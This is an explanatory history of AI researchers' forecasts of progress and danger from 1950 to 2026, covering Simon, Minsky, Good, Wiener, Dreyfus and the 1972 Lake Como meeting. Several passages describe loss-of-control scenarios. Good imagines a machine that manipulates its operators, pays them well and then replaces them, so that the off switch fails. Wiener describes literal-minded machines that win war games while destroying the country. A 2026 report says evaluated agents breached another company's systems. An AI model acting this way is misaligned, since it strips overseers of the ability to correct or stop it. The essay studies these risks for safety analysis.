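# How AI Researchers Have Judged the Pace of Progress and Its Dangers, from 1950 to 2026

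## What is meant by the pace of AI, its danger, and the time to act

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Within a few years of its founding in the 1950s, some of its leading researchers were publicly predicting when machines would match people, and researchers have done so ever since. They have also argued about whether the machines would be dangerous and whether anyone should act yet. Many of those judgments can now be compared with what happened. AI researchers have themselves compared their field with others, notably nuclear physics in the 1930s and genetics in the 1970s, where scientists had to decide what to do about a danger before anyone had seen it.

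How fast AI is advancing, how dangerous it could become and whether to act now are separate questions, though people often answer them as one. A person's forecast of when human-level machines will arrive doesn't show how dangerous that person thinks they will be. Yet listeners tend to assume that anyone who expects such machines soon is an alarmist and that anyone who expects them late sees nothing to worry about. These assumptions cause much of the confusion in old debates about AI.

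### What the word "AI" has covered

As Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, whose topics ranged from programming languages to artificial neurons. Much of the early work produced symbolic programs. A programmer wrote rules for handling symbols, such as chess moves or the steps of a proof, and the machine worked through the combinations. Expert systems, which became a business in the 1980s, applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow job. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites R1, a program that configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Nobody writes the rules for a neural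 network. It passes data through layers of simple connected units, and when it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. After enough examples, it has picked up patterns from the data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. A large language model is a very large neural network trained on text, at first by predicting what comes next. Today's chatbots run on such models, and so do most AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

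Bender argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was marketing from the start. Even if she is wrong about the marketing, her first point implies that "the pace of AI" always means how fast a particular method is improving at a particular kind of task. Success at one task has often been a poor guide to success at the next.

Old predictions can be judged against the state of AI in December 2026, outlined here. According to Bengio and colleagues, by the end of 2025 leading systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple instructions and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists. Progress since then has been rapid on tasks whose results are easy to check, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended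 work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Four terms

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) loosely means machines that can do every task as well as people, but each survey words it differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, used a stricter version called "high-level machine intelligence", which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage,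 such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

A forecast date means little without its definition, because wording of this kind can move the date by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing all *tasks*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked other respondents about machines doing all *occupations*, it gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers could not explain the 69-year gap.

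In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1959 that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Grace and colleagues gave their respondents a more exact version, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements speed up further improvement, and within five years technology is advancing more than ten times as fast. HLMI could arrive without such an explosion. Asked to suppose that HLMI existed, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession two years later, and a 60% chance after thirty years. So a person's view of the pace of AI includes at least how soon machines will match people and how fast they will improve after that.

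Loss of control has two current official definitions. In February, Bengio and colleagues, in a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up and Bengio co-chairs, defined it more broadly as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An episode that engineers end, as they did the Hugging Face breach, falls outside the February definition but could meet the September one. Both bodies agree on three conditions for loss of control: a system needs the capability to escape control, a tendency to use that capability, and surroundings that give it the chance. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked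 the capability for the severe scenarios they had in mind. In September, Bengio said that all three conditions had been met together that summer in a real system.

A danger is imminent if it would come from work already under way or about to begin, rather than from machines built in later decades. The word refers only to when the danger would come, not to how large it would be.

### Fast and safe, slow and dangerous

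A researcher can expect fast progress and little danger, or slow progress and great danger, without contradiction. Anna, an invented researcher, expects HLMI in ten years but puts the chance that it ends in catastrophe at 1%, because she thinks developers will notice bad behaviour in testing and correct it. Ben, also invented, expects HLMI in sixty years but puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%. He thinks nobody knows how to give a machine goals reliably, and he doubts that a few more decades will change that.

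Whether Anna or Ben should want action now depends on how long safeguards take to prepare, as well as on their estimates. If useful safeguards need fifteen years of work, Anna is already five years late, while Ben can wait forty-five. If they need fifty-five years, Ben can wait only five. The cost and likely usefulness of the work matter too. Anna might pay for cheap safeguards against a 1% risk but refuse expensive ones. Ben might hold back today because he expects work done sixty years ahead, on machines nobody can yet picture, to be useless.

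Real disagreements have the same structure. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by two questions, whether AI could transform society and whether institutions, regulation and habit will hold the transformation back. They place many heads of AI companies in the same group as some of the industry's strongest critics, as both expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to overcome these obstacles. The two sides agree about pace but disagree about action, since the critics want to slow the technology that the companies are building. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how quickly anyone feels the effects.

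Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues also treated these questions separately. Some of them read a description of a worry raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a highly advanced system would carry out a request literally even when the people making it had meant something else. A majority, 54%, called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. These answers are consistent, because a person can think a subject is neglected without thinking it should come first. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose a slower rate than the present one and 39% a faster one.

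Estimates of danger also vary with what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. This correlation could arise because the arguments in that research persuade people who read them, or because worried people seek them out.

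Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but that decisions made then would shape whether later systems did. The UN panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. Two days after the panel released its findings, Bengio told the members of the UN Security Council, "We must act now" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Someone can consistently urge action while leaving the probability open, but doing so requires an argument about the consequences of acting or waiting and how long measures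 take to prepare. That argument is also worth looking for in old warnings.

### How to read an old forecast

Readers mostly know old forecasts from single quoted lines. Muehlhauser traced many of them to their sources and concluded that people commonly exaggerate how extravagant some of the best-known ones were. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied having made one of the most famous. People can also mistake what a forecast was about. Muehlhauser reads the excitement of the early 1980s as mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. If he is right, the disappointment that followed is weak evidence about anybody's forecast of HLMI. Other forecasts, like "machines will soon think", are too vague to be judged right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead, found that forecasters often stated them too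 imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy.

Published predictions leave out the views of people who made no forecast. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon the field would reach anything like HLMI, and he suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write on the subject than optimists. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains the resulting bias in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest will not, so a later collector of predictions will find only the early dates. Surveys have less of this bias because every respondent gets the question. AI Impacts roughly estimates the error at less than a decade, based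 on the difference between surveys and public statements.

Surveys of AI researchers have a bias that no questionnaire can remove, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes this bias and suggests it could make forecasts earlier by decades.

Judging forecasters only by the forecasts that have already failed makes them look rasher than they were. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows this with an imaginary case, adapted here with round dates. Suppose three groups of forecasters make predictions, one each in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each group is divided equally between people who expect human-level AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010 it has not arrived. All three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts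 and one of the thirty-year forecasts have. Ten-year forecasts therefore make up half of the known failures, although they were only a third of all the predictions.

### What a 10% estimate commits anyone to

Many judgments about danger are small probabilities. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Someone who gives a danger a 10% chance expects it not to happen, so they are hardly proved wrong if it doesn't.

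When a predicted danger does not come, that is some evidence against the forecasters who thought it more likely. Suppose one forecaster gave a danger a 10% chance, another gave it 1%, and an observer thought them equally likely to be right. If the danger does not come, the observer's confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. If the danger does come, confidence in the first forecaster should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. That would still not refute the 1% estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

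A fair test needs many forecasts. If ten unrelated dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, there is still a 35% chance that none of them will (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). That chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are 29 dangers. Warnings about AI are related, because the people who give them draw on much the same arguments, so a long run of unfulfilled warnings is weaker evidence than their number suggests. A correct forecast of extinction also couldn't be confirmed afterward, because no one would be left to record it.

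A danger that never came may still have been worth guarding against. Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 million and has a 10% chance of happening, and a precaution costs $20 million and halves that chance. If people took the precaution in a hundred such cases, we would expect no disaster anyway in ninety, a disaster prevented in five, and a disaster despite the precaution in the other five. They would spend $2,000 million and save $5,000 million. But in ninety-five cases a historian would find a precaution and no disaster, and usually could not tell whether the precaution had made a difference. Historians have this problem with the temporary halt that geneticists called in the 1970s to some experiments on recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms.

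The same calculation can show that a precaution is not worth taking. If the chance of disaster had been 1%, halving it would have saved $5 million on average, less than the $20 million the precaution cost. At these costs, the precaution is worth taking only if the chance is above 4%. So the fair way to judge a past warning is to ask whether its probability was reasonable given the evidence people had at the time, and whether the proposed remedy would have worked and been worth its cost.

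## The founders of AI, 1950 to 1970

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed counting a machine as thinking if it could pass for a human when answering questions by teleprinter. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Most scientists at the time thought intelligent machines were impossible, I. J. Good recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). The researchers who founded AI as a field a few years later expected much faster progress than Turing did.

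### Simon and Minsky

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the address with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations research applied mathematics to problems with a measurable goal and a known method of solution, such as scheduling a factory's production. Simon said that most of an executive's important decisions were not like that. He thought computers could now start to handle those decisions too, using heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding a good answer without checking every possibility.

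Simon's evidence was a short list of programs, described in the long extracts that Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints. One had learned to tell two letters apart. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems, and others designed small electric motors, composed music or played a fair game of checkers. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, he said, in a "visible future", which he did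 not date.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised him as finding the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge. Burck reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that Simon still stood by the forecast, three years before its deadline. Simon had good reason to doubt the part about chess, since according to Burck no program could play much better than an advanced novice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline, and machines took longer still to discover and prove important theorems of their own.

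Some of the founders gave chess so much weight because they thought that whatever lay behind great chess also lay behind all intelligence. Muehlhauser found this belief in a history co-written by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, along with an objection anyone could have raised at the time, that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. The belief was wrong, since Deep Blue could do little except play chess. Nobody had tested it by 1957, so Simon had reason to give a much wider range of dates than he did.

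In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", now the most quoted sentence from this period. It comes from a passage about the jobs people would still have by 1980, though on its own it reads as a forecast of HLMI by that year. Simon expected work to be divided by comparative advantage, with machines taking the tasks in which their lead over people was relatively large and people keeping those in which it was relatively small. He thought people would go on driving earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unusual problem and providing services face to face.

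Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about HLMI. The passage doesn't quite show that, because people can have a comparative advantage in a task without being better at it. Suppose a machine can fill in a hundred ledgers a day or dig two ditches, while a person can fill in one ledger or dig one ditch. The machine is better at both, but each ditch it digs means fifty fewer ledgers, while each ditch the person digs means only one fewer. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to have people dig. Simon could have meant exactly what he wrote about technical ability and still have expected full employment in 1980. He did not promise a world without human work, though the quotation on its own suggests he did. His prediction about technical ability was wrong by a wide margin.

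Marvin Minsky of MIT expected progress to take longer. In 1961, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1964, Burck reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. Minsky also thought that a machine able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and might never come if they loafed. In 1967, he was "convinced" that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The 1964 and 1967 predictions both pointed to roughly the 1990s, which was too early, but Minsky was still allowing several times as long as Simon had allowed for chess.

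### I. J. Good's moving dates

Good published four estimates in eleven years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not arrive within a century, and guessed that if it did, it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) was about a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. His last estimate, which Muehlhauser traced to a 1970 article, was for the same kind of machine.

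| Published | What Good expected | His date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

These forecasts are not all about the same thing, and Good called the 1978 date a guess. Even so, by his estimates the machine was about as far away in 1970 as it had been in 1959.

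His early estimates relied heavily on hardware. In 1962 he reasoned that the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons and that electronic parts would soon run about a million times as fast. He put the cost of the machine at around $500 million, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. He had already noticed a weakness in this kind of argument. In his 1959 lecture, he mentioned that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as people, so having enough components evidently did not mean knowing how to connect them.

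Good predicted the methods of AI much more accurately than the dates. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly by reward and punishment, and to be fluent in ordinary language. That is a fair outline of the leading systems of 2026, though he also imagined the artificial neurons signalling to one another by tiny radio transmitters.

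### The quotation in *Life*

In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought fifteen years was more realistic.

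Minsky said he had never made the promise. Muehlhauser's sources agree that he protested as soon as the article came out, years before anyone could have proved the prediction wrong, which makes his denial more credible than one made after the prediction had failed. He wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".

Darrach was also careless about things that are easier to check. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team was changing computers during the visit and had shown him nothing, yet Darrach described the robot hurrying between offices. Raphael added that many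 of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

The dates also conflict with Minsky's other statements. Three to eight years from 1970 is 1973 to 1978, but his statements of 1964 and 1967 imply the 1990s. He may still have said something similar in conversation, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. But the quotation is too unreliable to use as evidence of what Minsky expected, and the remarks about fifteen years depend on the same reporter's account.

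### Researchers who expected less

Nobody polled AI researchers until 1972, so it is hard to say how many shared Simon's optimism. Some prominent people did not. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described what computers of the day did badly, and neither Minsky nor his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy could change his mind. Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A smartphone of the 2010s does arithmetic nearly three million times as fast as the 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than people do. The bet had no deadline, so he could never lose it, and Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

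Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had taken part in the Dartmouth project and spoke on the same panel. He said that a computer could imitate any machine, but only if someone could describe that machine exactly, and nobody could describe the brain. He suspected that recognising patterns or translating languages would need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that anyone could state, which is a good description of a modern neural network. Yet in 1963 Shannon expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons for a decade or two, and was more hopeful about heuristic programs like Simon's.

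In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500," but the partnership would be worth building in either case.

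The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early successes in games, translation and pattern recognition had given way to stagnation because programs worked through explicit possibilities one at a time. A good chess player, he argued, notices the part of the board that matters without examining the rest, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence from the situation, without applying any rule. He thought more rules and faster searching would not give programs these abilities. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who had also taken early successes as a sign that they were on the right track.

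AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus's report. Muehlhauser found that those who did reply often misrepresented it, in ways that were obvious from its text. Dreyfus had made this easier by writing that various things were impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the symbolic programs of the day. In 1967 he lost a game of chess to a program from MIT, and his opponents used the loss against him, although it did not show that the program's methods would lead to general intelligence.

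Historians still disagree about how good Dreyfus's arguments were. Muehlhauser expected to side with his critics, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he cannot know whether he would have thought so in 1965. Neural networks have since coped with context and ambiguity where hand-written rules had failed, which supports Dreyfus's narrower claim. But because they run on digital computers, their success also refutes the broader claim that his wording suggested.

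### Warnings about control

The idea that machines might take over is older than AI, but in a 1951 lecture Turing described a mechanism, in which machines might learn and improve themselves. He thought they would soon outstrip people, who would at some stage have to "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's earlier timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951. Turing thought that people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments.

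The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the trouble would start much sooner. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, he disagreed with the many people who dismissed the danger because they believed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. He cited a checkers program that could beat the man who had written it after ten to twenty hours of practice. The program changed the weight it gave to different features of the game, and so played in ways its author had not foreseen.

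Wiener warned of an imminent danger that did not depend on HLMI. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, and he declined to guess when a machine would play master chess, though friends in the field told him ten to twenty-five years. But he thought operators could understand too late what a machine was doing simply because it was faster than they were. It might also follow its instructions too literally. If an owner programmed a bottle factory for maximum output, he wrote, unsold bottles could bankrupt the business before the owner knew to stop production. He thought simpler automatic machines were probably already used to control the launching of weapons, and that learning machines might well come to do so. Those machines would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might win on points and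 destroy the country.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear that a machine will start wanting things for itself, but it does little to answer Wiener, who gave the example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner told it.

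Samuel had a better argument, which Burck reported in 1964. He said people can tell a machine how to do something only once they understand how to do it, so their understanding, and with it their control, must grow as fast as the machine's abilities. The one exception he allowed was a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought someone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion.

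Good thought the exception was the most likely route. He had pointed out in 1959 that people might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. So he and Samuel disagreed about the danger largely because they disagreed about how people would build intelligent machines. Good was right about that, and Samuel's argument is little reassurance about neural networks, whose builders do not write the rules that the networks learn. Samuel does not seem to have changed his mind. In 1981 comments on Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

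Good suggested remedies for the dangers he warned of, most of them in only a sentence or two. In 1959 he wrote that an intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He also feared a sudden change, because if no mechanical brain was much use until it reached a critical size, the world would go almost at once from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. In 1962 he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He supposed that this would happen by an American machine and a Russian one deciding to join together.

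In his most famous sentence, from the 1965 paper, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. People who quote it often leave out the final condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point. Yet he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. To value the machine, he started from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

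By 1970 Good had seen why turning off the power might not work. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, makes sure they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motives, as they do with politicians. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

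### Why so little followed

Some of the founders expected machines to overtake humanity within decades, and several said in print that people might lose control of them. Their warnings led to almost no research on preventing this. Turing, Good and Minsky plainly thought beyond human-level machines, although a common explanation for the lack of research is that the founders never did. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Minsky as saying it was unreasonable to think that machines would come close to human intelligence "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to".

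Public statements can't settle whether researchers privately believed their own forecasts, but Simon and Good appear to have. Simon defended his for years, when he could have let people forget them, and Good kept revising his dates and even estimated a budget. Much of the field published no forecasts and may never have expected such machines soon, so its inaction may need no explanation. Shannon's inaction fitted his forecast. Asked what people would do if machines grew smarter and began to take over, he answered that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if anyone ever had to cross it.

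Samuel's belief that control would come with understanding explains more. It was a natural belief for programmers in 1960, who wrote nearly every rule their machines followed. If it was true, ordinary progress in AI would also make machines safe, and nobody needed to work on safety separately. Samuel's own checkers program already showed the weakness in this belief, because it had improved until it played better than he did. But losing to it did him no harm, and he could attribute his losses to the machine's speed and memory.

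Burck put unemployment first among the fears about computers, ahead of the fears that machines would outclass people and that people would leave important decisions to them. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had written about this last danger in *Science*, warning that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. Burck thought their point was valid, but he took the fact that they had raised it as evidence that people were unlikely to overlook it.

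Embarrassment may also have kept some researchers from discussing the possibility of machines taking over. Good complained that the subject was taken seriously only in science fiction, and Burck noted that many researchers disliked even the phrase "artificial intelligence". In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". Researchers in such a field had a reason to avoid the subject, but nobody has found one from the period who admitted keeping quiet for that reason.

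It was also hard to know what to do. Nobody in 1970 could test a safeguard on a machine like the one Good had in mind, and his proposals about aims and the United Nations included nothing for engineers to build. Good argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so large that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. An association would have cost very little, so it was worth trying even for someone who thought Good's dates were far too early, though it is less clear how much it would have achieved. But his argument about the off switch did not depend on any particular machine, and people could have examined it in 1970 as well as they could decades later.

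## The 1972 meeting on Lake Como and the first poll of AI researchers

In August 1970 Donald Michie began asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a meeting about what intelligent machines might do to society. He had been a codebreaker with I. J. Good during the Second World War and now ran a department of machine intelligence, as he usually called AI, at the University of Edinburgh. After almost two years of letters, the foundation lent him Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como in Italy, and ten men met there from 11 to 15 June 1972. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructed the meeting from Michie's papers and the foundation's.

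### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Nine of the ten worked in computing. Besides Michie, they were John McCarthy and Cordell Green from Stanford, John Alan Robinson from Syracuse, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. Michie invited him as a "lay assessor". Michie also invited three other AI researchers, who could not come.

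Michie invited no historian, philosopher or political scientist. William Olson, the villa's director, thought that besides "computerologists" the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, attended, and he insisted that she was a full member of the conference. But Olson grouped her with the other wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

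The psychologist Richard Gregory, a former colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, did not attend either, though Michie had used Gregory's 1971 paper on the social implications of intelligent machines to persuade the foundation. Gregory argued that the important effects of a technology often start where nobody is looking. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which he blamed for poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people then fell ill. He also thought that some questions, such as whether a machine should act as a judge, were moral ones that measuring results could not settle. Michie's reading list also included Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, a critical new article by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and two technical papers that did not mention society, but it left out Wiener's 1960 warning.

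In April 1971 Michie planned to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", and he described its subject only in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell argues that the new title moved attention from what researchers owed society to what might happen to it, and made room for benefits. She suspects that Michie was worried about money, because the mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the government and Michie knew before the meeting that the review would criticize work like his. That is plausible, but she cites no letter in which Michie explains the change. He may simply have taken the phrase "social implications" from the title of Gregory's paper, which was the model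 for the meeting.

According to Green's outline, the group discussed people losing freedom as machines took over their decisions, and losing control of systems too complicated to understand. They feared that automatic networks would run cities without regard for human values, that machines would help "political megalomaniacs", and that even democracies might use them to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. They also expected countries to compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence. They could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers into "mixed societies". Green's list of benefits was about as long, and ranged from aids for artists and composers to an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

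Michie (1973) described a more concrete version in *Nature*, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Computer networks would come to control a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks, and would later become able to plan and make decisions on their own. Residents might then depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Michie suggested auditing programs, teaching people how to use intelligent systems, and researching programs that could understand other programs. The group at the villa had also considered state control of access to large databases.

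Powell criticises the group for focusing narrowly on a future in which machines match people, but their list of risks was broader than that. A government can spy on its citizens with machines far short of human level, and Michie expected the backbone of his city networks to grow out of ordinary computing whether or not AI succeeded.

At the end they all signed a short conclusion, but nobody committed to doing anything further. In it they acknowledged "increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but said that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree".

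### McCarthy's letter

In a letter to Michie of 21 April 1972, McCarthy had set out in eleven numbered points what he would argue. He began by saying that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way. He did not know how long this would take, because it needed some fundamental discoveries, and researchers had probably not identified the main problems yet. It might need a genius like Newton or Einstein. It might take five hundred years, "but it may be only five years".

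This range became McCarthy's standard answer. Muehlhauser could trace it back only to 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Muehlhauser therefore guessed that McCarthy had been about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky in the field's first years. That may be right, since a former colleague wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. But by 1972 at the latest, he had stopped predicting a specific date.

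A forecaster who gives a range of five to five hundred years commits to very little. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of such a machine within twenty years is only 3%. If every doubling of the time is equally likely, so that five to ten years is as probable as 250 to 500, the chance is 30%. McCarthy didn't indicate which he meant, though a government would have far more reason to prepare if it believed the chance was 30% rather than 3%.

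He expected machines to be people's equals only briefly, because a program as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent as soon as someone ran it on the next generation of computer. He doubted that machines would want freedom or power, since programmers would have to make a special effort to give them such desires. He thought it would be easier and better to have machines advise people on how to reach their goals within set limits, and that people could devise safeguards that let them understand the consequences of taking a computer's advice. He found it hardest to predict how people would stay motivated once they knew everything about the universe and only the laws of physics limited their power.

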